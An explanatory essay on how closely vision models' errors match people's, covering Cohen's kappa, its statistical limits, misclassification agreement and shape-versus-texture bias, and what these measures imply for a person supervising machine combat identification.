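# Error consistency between people and large pretrained vision models, and what it means for supervising combat identification

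## What does it mean for a person and a machine to make the same mistakes?

Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same images wrong more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Psychologists and machine learning researchers use it to compare people with vision models, programs that assign labels to pictures. The comparison matters in practice wherever a person has to check a machine's labels. One example is combat identification, the military task of working out whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian. If nobody corrects a wrong label, people can be killed.

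Suppose two machines each label 100 vehicles and get 20 wrong, so both are 80% accurate. Machine A mislabels vehicles that are far away or half hidden behind trees, and people looking at the same pictures get those wrong too. Machine B labels the distant vehicles correctly but mislabels 20 that stand in the open in good light, which anyone would recognise. A person overseeing Machine A can guess which pictures it will get wrong, because they would struggle with the same ones, but a second look from them may not help much. A second look would correct all of Machine B's errors, but nothing about those 20 pictures shows that they need one. Someone who has to inspect all 100 closely might as well do the job without the machine.

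Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. On *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those that models usually learn from, error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed the measure because two observers can reach the same accuracy by very different strategies. Raw agreement is little better than accuracy for detecting such differences, because it is high whenever both observers are accurate. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) points out that two observers who are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never miss the same image.

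The word "same" is also ambiguous. Error consistency records only whether each observer was right or wrong, so a truck that the machine labels a tank and the person labels a bus counts as a shared error. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu and Bikakis, 2024) proposes a stricter measure, misclassification agreement, which looks at whether two observers who both misclassify an image choose the same wrong label. This matters when a person checks a machine's labels, because if the two choose different wrong labels, the disagreement at least gives the person a reason to pause.

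### How a vision model assigns a label

A vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 points, each with three colour values. It passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score for every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its answer. During training, a program runs labelled images through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that the correct labels score higher.

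This procedure does not require the model to use the features that a person would use. The model can use any pattern that predicts the label in the training images, so one that learned tanks mainly from desert photographs could come to depend on the sand. A standard model also does not decline to answer. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports that when photographs were covered in heavy random noise, the network ResNet-152 labelled nearly all of them "bottle", whatever they showed. People's answers to degraded images stayed spread roughly evenly over the available categories.

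For years the standard training collection was ImageNet, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A large pretrained vision model learns from far more than that before anyone applies it to a particular task, such as telling one armoured vehicle from another. The larger collections in the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues had from 14 million to 940 million images. *Comparative Vision Science*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that training on this scale makes it harder to tell which images are out-of-distribution for a model, that is, unlike anything in its training.

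Three families of model recur in the research. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image to pick up local patterns such as edges and textures, and combines them layer by layer into larger ones. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the start. A vision-language model learns from images together with text, and can match an image to words or, in some cases, answer questions about it. The best-known example in this research is CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. The families overlap because "vision-language" describes the training, while the other two names describe the internal layout. For example, the version of CLIP in the 2021 comparison contains a vision transformer.

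### Giving people and models the same test

The usual experiment consists of short, timed trials, which Geirhos and colleagues described in detail in 2018. The participant sits in a dark room with their chin on a rest and looks at a small square in the middle of a screen for 300 milliseconds (ms). An image then replaces the square for 200 ms, followed by a mask of random noise for another 200 ms. Finally, 16 category icons appear for 1,500 ms, and the participant clicks the one that best fits the image, guessing if unsure. Five of the categories are vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck), and the rest are animals and household objects. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Trials without a click, about 2% of the total, were counted as wrong.

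Comparing a network with people on this test requires mapping ImageNet's 1,000 labels to the test's 16 categories, since ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog and participants can choose only "dog". In 2018 the researchers added up the network's scores for all the labels in each category and took the category with the highest total as its answer. In the 2020 work they averaged the scores instead, which removes the advantage that a sum gives to categories with many labels.

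The brief exposure and the mask are meant to make the comparison between people and networks fairer. In the brain, later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones, whereas a standard network passes the image through once, and the mask limits that feedback. As a result, the experiment records the errors people make at a glance. In the 2021 paper, Geirhos and colleagues accept that people might do better with more time. Someone who can study a screen for ten seconds and zoom in may well make fewer mistakes, and different ones. The participants in 2018 were also students, with no stated training in recognising military vehicles, so any measured similarity between "human" and machine errors is based on untrained people who saw each image only briefly.

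Most of the images in these tests are distorted because people and networks make too few errors on ordinary photographs for a reliable comparison. In the data that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann analysed, both scored about 96% on plain ImageNet photographs. At that accuracy, each observer would make six or seven errors in a set of 160 images. If the two erred independently, they would miss the same image about once in every four sets, so one shared error more or less could change the result. Researchers therefore make errors more common by adding noise, blurring the image, lowering its contrast, or reducing the object to an outline or silhouette.

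Images can be too distorted for a useful comparison of mistakes. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed human results for 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, and in 11 of them people did no better than chance. Agreement between people about which images were hard also fell sharply in those 11, as expected if everyone was guessing. Xu and colleagues therefore graded images by how far human accuracy drops, since a given setting on a blur filter has no obvious equivalent on a noise filter.

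It is unclear how far this applies to a battlefield. Blur and low contrast roughly resemble the effects of haze, dusk and long range. Cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, help identify which visual cues an observer relies on, but they have no counterpart in what a military sensor would record.

### Molecular psychophysics

The idea of comparing observers one image at a time comes from research on hearing. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, had mostly worked with averages over hundreds of trials. In 1964, David Green argued that it should aim to predict a person's response to each stimulus. He called this approach "molecular" and the study of averages "molar". *FastACI* (Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet, 2025) quotes the prediction that the arrival of the molecular approach "seems as inevitable as the development of more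 quantitative theories of sensory functions".

Less than a decade later, Ahumada and Lovell put it into practice, as Osses and colleagues recount. Listeners tried to detect a pure tone in noise, and the researchers related the particular noise on each trial to the listener's answer. This showed, as a percentage of correct answers could not have, that energy at the tone's frequency pushed listeners towards reporting a tone, while energy at frequencies just above and below it pushed them the other way.

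Green also expected accuracy to become a poor way of judging models of perception once the models were good enough. Vision models reached that point, and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann cite Green as the inspiration for checking errors image by image. Their method requires everyone to see the same images. In the 2018 experiments, which comprised 82,880 trials, different people saw different images, so the researchers had to collect new human data on twelve kinds of distortion for the 2021 study.

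According to *Beyond accuracy*, matching errors are a necessary but not sufficient sign that two observers work in the same way. Two sorting algorithms, for example, can go through quite different steps and return the same ordered list. For a person checking a machine, the errors matter more than the steps behind them. But if the steps differ, errors that match on one set of images might not match on the next, and war produces many new kinds of image.

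### Combat identification and its supervisor

The US Army's manual of military terms, *FM 1-02.1*, defines combat identification as reaching an "accurate characterization of detected objects" sufficient to support a decision about engaging them. The certainty required therefore depends on the decision. Knowing that a shape is a tracked vehicle may justify watching it but would rarely justify firing at it.

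A machine can recognise a truck correctly and still be wrong about whether it is hostile, because two armies may drive the same model and a civilian may own one. People identifying targets also draw on plans, reports and the known positions of friendly units. The laboratory tests described above cover only one part of this task, recognising what is in the picture.

The supervisor is the person who monitors the machine's identifications and can accept, question or override them. The supervisor has to sense which identifications deserve doubt, particularly when the machine produces more than anyone can examine, and then identify those more accurately than the machine did. With Machine A the first task is easy and the second is hard, while the reverse is true with Machine B.

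One response is to build machines whose errors are more like ours. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that societies have long experience of guarding against human error: casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery. Someone who makes mistakes in calculus will probably also admit to not knowing much calculus, but a language model's errors occur at seemingly random points, without such a warning. If AI errors were more human-like, the existing safeguards would work on them too. Schneier and Sanders suggest two directions for research, which are engineering language models to make more human-like errors and developing new safeguards for the errors that models make now. They discuss only text, so applying their argument to images is a further step.

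Applied to vision, the hypothesis is that a supervisor can foresee a machine's errors more easily when they resemble human errors. The supervisor would rely on belief projection, assuming that the machine judges an image as they do, and for Machine A this would be correct. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that human errors tend to follow from conditions such as poor lighting or an awkward angle, which a supervisor can see in the picture, while models are more prone to errors such as mistaking two different people for the same person. It also reports that users are more forgiving of errors that are predictable or resemble human reasoning, but this does not show that supervisors can foresee those errors, as the hypothesis requires.

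Forgiving a machine's errors may even work against the supervisor. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people rated a system as less accurate after it failed on something easy than after it failed on something hard. Its preregistered prediction was that errors on easy tasks would discourage people from using an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks would, because they are more surprising. By that reasoning, Machine B would soon make its supervisor suspicious, while Machine A could make just as many errors and keep the supervisor's confidence.

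The opposing worry is that shared errors go uncaught. Suppose the supervisor, working alone, would also misidentify 20 of the 100 vehicles, all of them distant or half hidden. The supervisor and Machine A would both get the same 20 wrong, compared with about four if their errors were independent. With Machine B there would be no shared errors, because at least one of the pair would be right about every vehicle. The potential gain from combining observers who make different mistakes is called complementarity, but benefiting from it depends on knowing which of the two to believe each time.

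Something like this may have happened in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), an experiment in which researchers told people how confident an AI was in its answers. This helped people judge when to trust the AI but did little to improve the decisions they made with its help. The researchers tentatively suggested that people and the AI tended to err on the same cases, so knowing when to doubt the AI did not help people find a better answer. They expected the information to be more useful where people and the AI tended to err on different cases, but did not test this.

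## How is agreement on errors measured, and how far can the number be trusted?

Researchers use Cohen's kappa (κ) to measure where real models fall between Machine A, which shared all of its supervisor's errors, and Machine B, which shared none. Jacob Cohen published the statistic in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues adapted it to errors by recording each answer only as right or wrong before comparing the two observers.

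### From counts to κ

The calculation starts with the observed agreement, which is the share of images that the two observers both get right or both get wrong. Some agreement would arise even if their errors had nothing to do with each other. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, they would both be right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both be wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Adding these gives the agreement expected by chance:

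expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ compares the agreement beyond this level with the most that could lie beyond it:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a machine each label 80 of 100 vehicles correctly, and both are wrong on the same 12. Each is then wrong alone on another 8, and both are right on the remaining 72. The observed agreement is (72 + 12) / 100 = 0.84, and the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

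The same figure is easier to understand as a count of disagreements. If the pair's errors were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on 32 vehicles, but this happens on 16, half as many. The number of disagreements divided by the number expected by chance is 1 − κ. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports its results in this form. It put the same 960 questions about pictures to people and to 20 vision-language models. One model, SigLIP, disagreed with the majority of people who had glimpsed each picture on about 370 questions, where independent errors would have produced about 430. The ratio is 0.87, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.13.

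Two observers who are each 80% accurate would share four errors in 100 images by chance, giving a κ of 0. If they shared fewer, κ would be negative. Machine B shares no errors with a supervisor who is also 80% accurate, so its κ would be −0.25, the lowest possible at those accuracies. Machine A, which makes errors on exactly the same images as the supervisor, would have a κ of 1.

### When one observer is more accurate

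κ is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. Suppose the machine improves to 95%, and all five of its errors fall among the person's 20. Both are right on 80 vehicles and wrong on five, so the observed agreement is 0.85. The expected agreement is 0.77, and κ is about 0.35. No other arrangement of the errors could raise it, because the person's remaining 15 errors have to fall on vehicles that the machine labels correctly. Yet every error the machine makes is one that the person makes too.

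A poor machine can have a higher κ. If it is only 50% accurate and its 50 errors include all 20 of the person's, κ is 0.40, although the person would have labelled 30 of those 50 vehicles correctly. The table compares the three cases, with the person 80% accurate in each.

| Machine's accuracy | Shared errors | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ | Share of machine errors that the person also makes |
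|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 40% |

κ is therefore not the chance that a machine error is also a human error. That chance may matter more to a supervisor, who wants to know how many of the machine's errors fall on pictures they would find hard themselves. When the accuracies are equal, it is easy to work out from κ: it equals the error rate plus κ times the accuracy, which in the first row is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. When they differ, a reader needs both accuracies as well as κ to recover how many errors the pair share. Studies that publish only an average κ over many pairs do not allow this.

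κ is limited because, as Geirhos and colleagues showed, the observed agreement can never exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. In their 2020 data, ten people identified 87% of line drawings on average, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, identified 14%. For a person and a network with those accuracies, κ cannot exceed about 0.05, whichever images each gets wrong. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.12 for cue-conflict images (accuracies of 78% and 18%) and about 0.55 for silhouettes (75% and 54%). Across the networks they tested, κ with people was close to zero for line drawings and cue-conflict images and higher for silhouettes. Differences in accuracy could account for much of that pattern. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that κ "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it".

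*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that κ is 0 whenever one observer makes no errors and the other makes at least one. A машине that makes no errors therefore gets the same score as one that errs at random. If neither observer makes an error, the formula divides by zero and κ is undefined. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) puts the highest κ that any model could reach on the widely used model-vs-human benchmark at 0.674, with an accuracy of 67%.

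### κ as a share of copied answers

Klein and colleagues also explain κ with a model in which, on each image, the machine either copies the person's result, right or wrong, or produces its own result independently at the same accuracy. κ is the probability of copying. In the example where both are 80% accurate, a κ of 0.5 means copying on half the images. On the other half, they would still agree 68% of the time by chance, so the total agreement would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84, which matches the count. The model only describes how much the results overlap, so it is useful even if the machine copied nothing.

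When the accuracies differ, the probability of copying has to be multiplied by a correction factor. If p₁ is the accuracy of the observer whose results the other copies, the factor is:

2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − expected agreement)

With the person at 80% accuracy and the machine at 95%, this factor is 0.32 / 0.23, or about 1.39. The κ of 0.35 then describes a machine that copies the person on 25% of the images and is right on all the others. If the person copies the machine instead, the factor is about 0.41, and the same κ describes a person who copies the machine on 84% of the images and is wrong on all the others. A single value of κ can therefore represent very different amounts of copying, depending on which observer is the reference.

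The factor is exactly 1 when the reference observer is right half the time, so κ then equals the probability of copying, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models of different accuracies with people on images that people get right half the time.

This makes κ easier to interpret, but a difference in accuracy still limits how high it can be. If people score 50% and a machine scores 95%, the machine can have copied at most 10% of their results, so κ cannot exceed 0.1. A machine much more accurate than its supervisor will therefore have a low κ, no matter how human-like its few errors are.

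### How many images are enough

With only 100 images, κ depends heavily on a few of them. One more shared error raises κ by 0.06 if both observers are 80% accurate, and by 0.21 if both are 95% accurate, when each makes only five errors. Even so, researchers have often published κ without confidence intervals, as with the range of 0.15 to 0.45 on LAION-C.

Klein and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for κ by bootstrapping. A program randomly draws as many images as the experiment contained, with repeats allowed, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates κ and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

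Researchers can also use the copy model to estimate the interval before collecting data, by simulating two observers with a chosen κ. For a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 comparison by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues. Intervals were wider still when the observers were almost always right or almost always wrong. In those cases, small samples also tended to give κ values that were too low, because a resample can leave out all of an observer's few errors, which sets κ to 0.

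They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials from each observer, at an accuracy of about 75% and no higher than 90%. In the 2020 data, the cue-conflict experiment had 1,280 trials per observer, but the experiments with line drawings and silhouettes had only 160. The 75% target is a compromise. People lose motivation when a task is too hard, but at 75% the correction factor is no longer 1, so κ again depends partly on the machine's accuracy.

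An armed force would find it hard to measure κ for its own systems. It would need a thousand images that trained personnel get wrong about a quarter of the time, and it would have to know the true identity of every vehicle in them.

### What survived the reanalysis

Klein and colleagues applied bootstrapping to the 2021 comparison, which tested 52 models on 17 kinds of altered image, typically with four to six people for each kind. A model's published score is κ averaged first across people, then across strengths of distortion, and finally across kinds of distortion. Klein and colleagues repeated this calculation for 10,000 resamples.

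The main finding, that people are more consistent with each other than models are with people, held up. The ranking of the models was less certain. Each model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours, so it was unclear which of two adjacent models was more human-like. But the overall order was fairly stable. Klein and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It averaged 0.88, so about 6% of pairs swapped places in a typical resample.

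They also examined Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain and includes κ among its measures. Brain-Score does not store the models' answers to individual images, so the researchers simulated them with the copy model, assuming each model's accuracy was in the middle of the possible range. A version of CLIP ranked first, but any of the top ten models could have been second.

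Two models may differ in how human-like they are even when their intervals overlap. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, point out that when models answer the same images, bootstrapping the difference between them gives a tighter result than comparing their separate intervals. A paired test might therefore detect some of the differences that Klein and colleagues could not resolve.

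Confidence intervals also don't correct for unequal accuracy. Klein and colleagues note that two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a model, so one would expect a higher κ between people for that reason alone. Their reanalysis shows that the gap between people and machines is not due to chance in the selection of images. It leaves open how much of the gap reflects which images are misclassified and how much reflects only the number of errors.

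### The human yardstick

Researchers usually judge a model's κ against the human–human ceiling, the average κ between pairs of people, but individual pairs can differ widely from that average. Athreya and Malladi reanalysed ten people's answers to 80 silhouettes and found a mean κ of 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. A machine's errors could therefore be very similar to one supervisor's but have little in common with another's.

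The word "ceiling" is also misleading, because a model can exceed it. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones, and four matched or slightly exceeded the human average, scoring between 0.54 and 0.59. This does not make them more human than people, because the most typical person scored 0.616 when compared with the other nine combined.

Agreement also depends on how people view the images. Kang and colleagues measured how well one person's results agreed with the majority of the others under four conditions. When people saw a picture for 80 ms and read the question only afterwards, κ was 0.37. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, it was 0.63. Guessing probably explains part of the difference. The questions had two possible answers, so people who saw too little to answer would be right or wrong roughly at random, which makes their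 errors less consistent.

Benchmarks such as Brain-Score divide a model's κ by the human–human κ, so the result depends on which human–human value is used. A model with a κ of 0.3 would reach 81% of the human value for a glimpse but only 48% for an unhurried search. The task of a supervisor with time to study the screen is closer to the unhurried search than to the brief exposures in most of the vision experiments.

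### Other ways to compare errors

Misclassification agreement, the stricter measure from Xu and Bikakis, also considers which wrong label each observer chose. It applies Cohen's formula to the observers' labels for only the images that both got wrong. Xu and Bikakis compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who miss the same question may simply have found it hard, but if they keep choosing the same wrong option, they may share a misunderstanding.

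Suppose the 12 vehicles that both the person and the machine misidentified are all trucks, and each observer calls six of them tanks and six buses. Their labels would match half the time by chance. If they match for ten of the 12, misclassification agreement is (0.83 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.67. If they match for only six, it is 0. In both cases κ for the full set of 100 vehicles is still 0.5.

The two measures often diverge. Xu and Bikakis found many pairs with a high κ but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images where both observers did badly. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern among people viewing images with very low contrast, who agreed closely on which images were unrecognisable but seldom on what to call them. Something similar may happen in haze or at dusk, and the differing labels would then give a supervisor some warning. Misclassification agreement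 is less reliable when there are few shared errors. In the example with a 95% accurate machine, it would be calculated from only five vehicles.

Another measure, class-level error divergence, can compare two observers even if they saw different images. For each true class, such as trucks, it compares how the two observers' errors are distributed over the wrong labels. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, and gives more weight to classes with more errors. A researcher could use it to compare a new machine with records of past human misidentifications. The result could show that both tend to mistake trucks for tanks, but not whether they would mistake the same individual trucks.

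Using this measure, Xu and colleagues found that people's patterns of confusion depended much more on how hard the images were than on the type of distortion. Tests on slightly degraded images may therefore be a poor guide to the mistakes people make on badly degraded ones.

Decision variable correlation compares the internal activity behind two observers' answers. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, record the activity that images from two categories, such as cars and boats, produce in a network or a brain. They find the direction in that activity that best separates the two categories, and score each image by how far it lies towards one or the other. The measure is the correlation between two observers' scores across images within a category. Because the scores are graded, the measure does not depend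 on where each observer draws the line between "car" and "boat", and it can separate consistency from accuracy better than κ does.

Qian and colleagues attribute the low κ between people and models in the 2020 study at least partly to unequal accuracy. They show that κ cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²) for two observers whose accuracies differ by d. For a gap of 0.15 this limit is about 0.71, but observers can only reach it if their accuracies lie equally far above and below 50%. Accuracies of 95% and 80% are both well above 50%, so the limit for that pair is much lower, at 0.35.

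They also argue that κ can be too high. If two observers both favour certain labels, they will tend to be right and wrong on the same images, even if they judge the evidence differently. Qian and colleagues found that averaging label scores in the 2020 study gave the networks strong preferences for some categories. They conclude that these preferences produced the very high κ between networks.

Their own results suggest that unequal accuracy does not fully explain the gap. They compared 43 models with recordings from two macaque monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between models and monkeys. This is indirect evidence about people, and it comes from about 100 neurons in each animal.

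Decision variable correlation has little direct use in combat identification, because nobody is likely to record from the neurons of a person supervising a weapon. It is also designed to ignore biases that the supervisor and the machine share, which could be a drawback there. If both tend to label uncertain cases "hostile", they will misidentify the same civilians, and κ would reflect those shared errors while decision variable correlation would leave out the bias behind them.

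### Why matching errors do not prove a shared strategy

Matching errors are a necessary sign of a shared strategy, so a κ near zero is evidence against one. This reasoning works best when the observers' accuracies are similar and their answers are repeatable. Xu and Bikakis note that both people and machines can answer differently when shown the same image again, and such lapses lower κ even between observers who use the same strategy.

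A high κ is not enough to show that a model recognizes objects the way people do, because some images are hard for almost anyone. Observers who rely on quite different features will all fail to identify a truck that covers only a few pixels. Athreya and Malladi show that, when a model is compared with a group of people, κ is proportional to the covariance between whether the model is right about each image and the share of people who are right about it. κ therefore measures whether the model tends to be wrong on the images that people tend to get wrong, and they stress that such agreement does not imply human-like mechanisms inside the model.

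CORnet-S, whose design imitates feedback connections in the brain, had a κ of 0.71 with ResNet-50, which has no such connections. Geirhos and colleagues took this high κ as a sign that the two networks used similar strategies. If Qian and colleagues are right, part of the agreement came from how the researchers converted the networks' scores into answers.

Agreement on errors can be superficial, and changing the images can reveal this. Xu and colleagues found that convolutional networks made fairly human-like errors on mildly distorted images, but that their κ with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. One explanation they suggest is that shape and texture usually indicate the same answer in a mildly distorted image, so a network that relies on texture and a person who relies on shape can succeed and fail on the same images until the distortion removes the texture.

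## Do large models recognise objects by shape, as people do?

Researchers test whether a model relies on shape or texture by using images in which the two conflict. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both match "cat", so a correct answer doesn't show which the model used. If researchers replace the fur with elephant skin, the answer "cat" indicates that the model used shape, and "elephant" indicates texture. The difference could matter in combat identification because a crew can change a vehicle's paint far more easily than its outline.

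### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) built the standard set of cue-conflict images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. Most of the texture photographs showed either a close-up of animal skin or fur or many copies of a manufactured object side by side. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the study labelled correctly.

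They then combined objects with textures by style transfer. A program passes a photograph of each through a neural network. It records where features such as edges and curves appear in the object photograph, and which features tend to occur together in the texture photograph, wherever they are. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the layout of features matches the object and the mix of features matches the texture. This produced 1,280 images in 16 categories. Researchers exclude the 80 whose shape and texture belong to the same category, leaving 1,200.

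Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that follow either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The calculation excludes all other answers. If a model labels the cat with elephant skin as a "clock", that trial doesn't affect its score.

A model can therefore have a high shape bias while recognising very little. If it names the shape on 96 of the 1,200 images, the texture on 24, and something else on the remaining 1,080, its shape bias is 96 / 120 = 0.80, although it named the shape on only 8% of the images. A model with 960 shape answers and 240 texture answers also scores 0.80. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same percentages to show that the ratio does not reveal how well a model recognises either cue.

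A model's shape bias can rise because the model has become worse at recognising textures. A model that gives 480 shape answers and 480 texture answers has a shape bias of 0.50. If it can no longer recognise three quarters of those textures and answers "clock" instead, it still has 480 shape answers but only 120 texture answers, and its shape bias rises to 0.80.

### How scores changed as models grew

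In the 2018 experiments, people had a shape bias of 0.96. AlexNet had the highest of the four networks, at 0.43, while the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16 scored 0.22 and 0.17. When shown an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet itself encouraged networks to rely on texture, because local detail is often enough to label its photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70% of them. The researchers therefore repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On the repainted images, the patch-based network's top-five score was only 10%, even after training on them. ResNet-50 learned to label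 them much better, and its shape bias rose from 0.22 to 0.81. The same design could therefore favour texture or shape, depending on its training images. But the retrained ResNet-50 was less accurate on ordinary photographs, labelling 60% correctly, compared with 76% for the standard version.

Some much larger models later reached high shape-bias scores without stylised training. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable numbers, pretrained on about four billion images. According to *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), one version had a shape bias of 0.87, the highest for any vision model at the time. But scale alone does not guarantee a high score. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an openly available relative of CLIP trained on about two billion images with text, scores 0.60 in the comparison by Wolff and colleagues.

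A model can also learn to favour shape without large scale. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on 1.5 million images that were blurred, faint and short of colour at first and became clearer during training, roughly as a child's sight develops. One version reached a shape bias of 0.90, compared with 0.34 after conventional training. There was a trade-off with accuracy. A version with a shape bias of 0.83 was about four percentage points less accurate than the conventional network, while one with 0.70 was about two points more accurate.

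### Vision-language models and prompts

Vision-language models that answer questions about pictures fall between the early networks and people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed cue-conflict images to a range of these models and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. Shape bias ranged from 0.53 to 0.74. The models chose either the shape or the texture category on 79% of images on average, so the scores are based on most of the images.

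A user can partly change what such a model relies on by changing the question. Prompts that asked for the shape or the texture moved shape bias between 0.49 and 0.72. Some of these prompts were written by another language model that searched for effective wording. Prompts pushed models towards texture more easily than towards shape. People also have trouble switching fully to texture. In a control experiment from the original study, people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still had a shape bias of about 0.70.

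The models' outputs also gave little sign that shape and texture conflicted. Gavrikov and colleagues examined the probabilities that three models assigned to the labels and found that one label usually received nearly all the probability. For one of the models, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture labels were the two most probable on only 18% of images. A supervisor who looked at the second most probable label would usually not learn that the texture suggested a different object.

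Prompts also shift newer models' preferences, but only partly. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on seven other conflicts. The closest to shape against texture used hybrid images, which combine the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse structure 80% of the time, but no model did so more than 61% of the time. In the four models the researchers tried to steer, prompts written to favour coarse structure raised the rate to 68% at most.

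Prompts worked far better when the conflict was between an object and a word printed over it. Qwen3.5-9B followed the word 12% of the time under a neutral prompt and 98.5% of the time when told to. The difference seems to lie in what the model's image-processing part passes to its language part. A simple classifier could read both the object and the word from the model's internal activity almost perfectly, but it recovered coarse and fine content much less reliably. An instruction cannot easily select information that the language part never receives in usable form. Training a small set of extra inputs to the image-processing part raised reliance on coarse structure to about 99% in two models, but someone at a console could not do this by typing an instruction.

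Preferring shape is also different from being good at recognising it. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect on both. Lu and colleagues tested models on pictures in which the elements of a scene together form a larger shape. Even when told to look for a hidden shape, GPT-4o named it in 15% of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%, while the best version of the small ResNet-50 reached 36%. Both commercial models are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

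### What critics say the test measures

Critics object to the images as well as to the ratio. The test can reveal a preference only if both cues are recognisable. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify shapes and textures in the cue-conflict set and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two people. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. People may therefore have favoured shape partly because they could not make out the textures. Texture strength also affects models. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), every model's shape bias rose when the researchers made the background texture fainter.

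Measured shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. Given an image with the shape of a cat, a network trained on ImageNet might rank "rabbit" first and "cat" second. If "rabbit" is not on the list, its answer becomes "cat" and counts as a shape answer. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks named the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21% when all their labels were allowed. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Dividing the average shape figure by the sum of the two averages gives a shape bias of 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

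Kim and colleagues propose showing shape and texture in separate images and scoring each by how high the model ranks the correct label among all its labels. The score is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. This distinguishes a model that has learned more about shape from one that has only lost texture. When they stored the numbers inside ResNets less precisely, which makes a network smaller, shape bias on the old images rose even as accuracy fell. On the new images, recognition of both cues declined. The older score could therefore mislead an armed force that compressed a model to fit on a drone.

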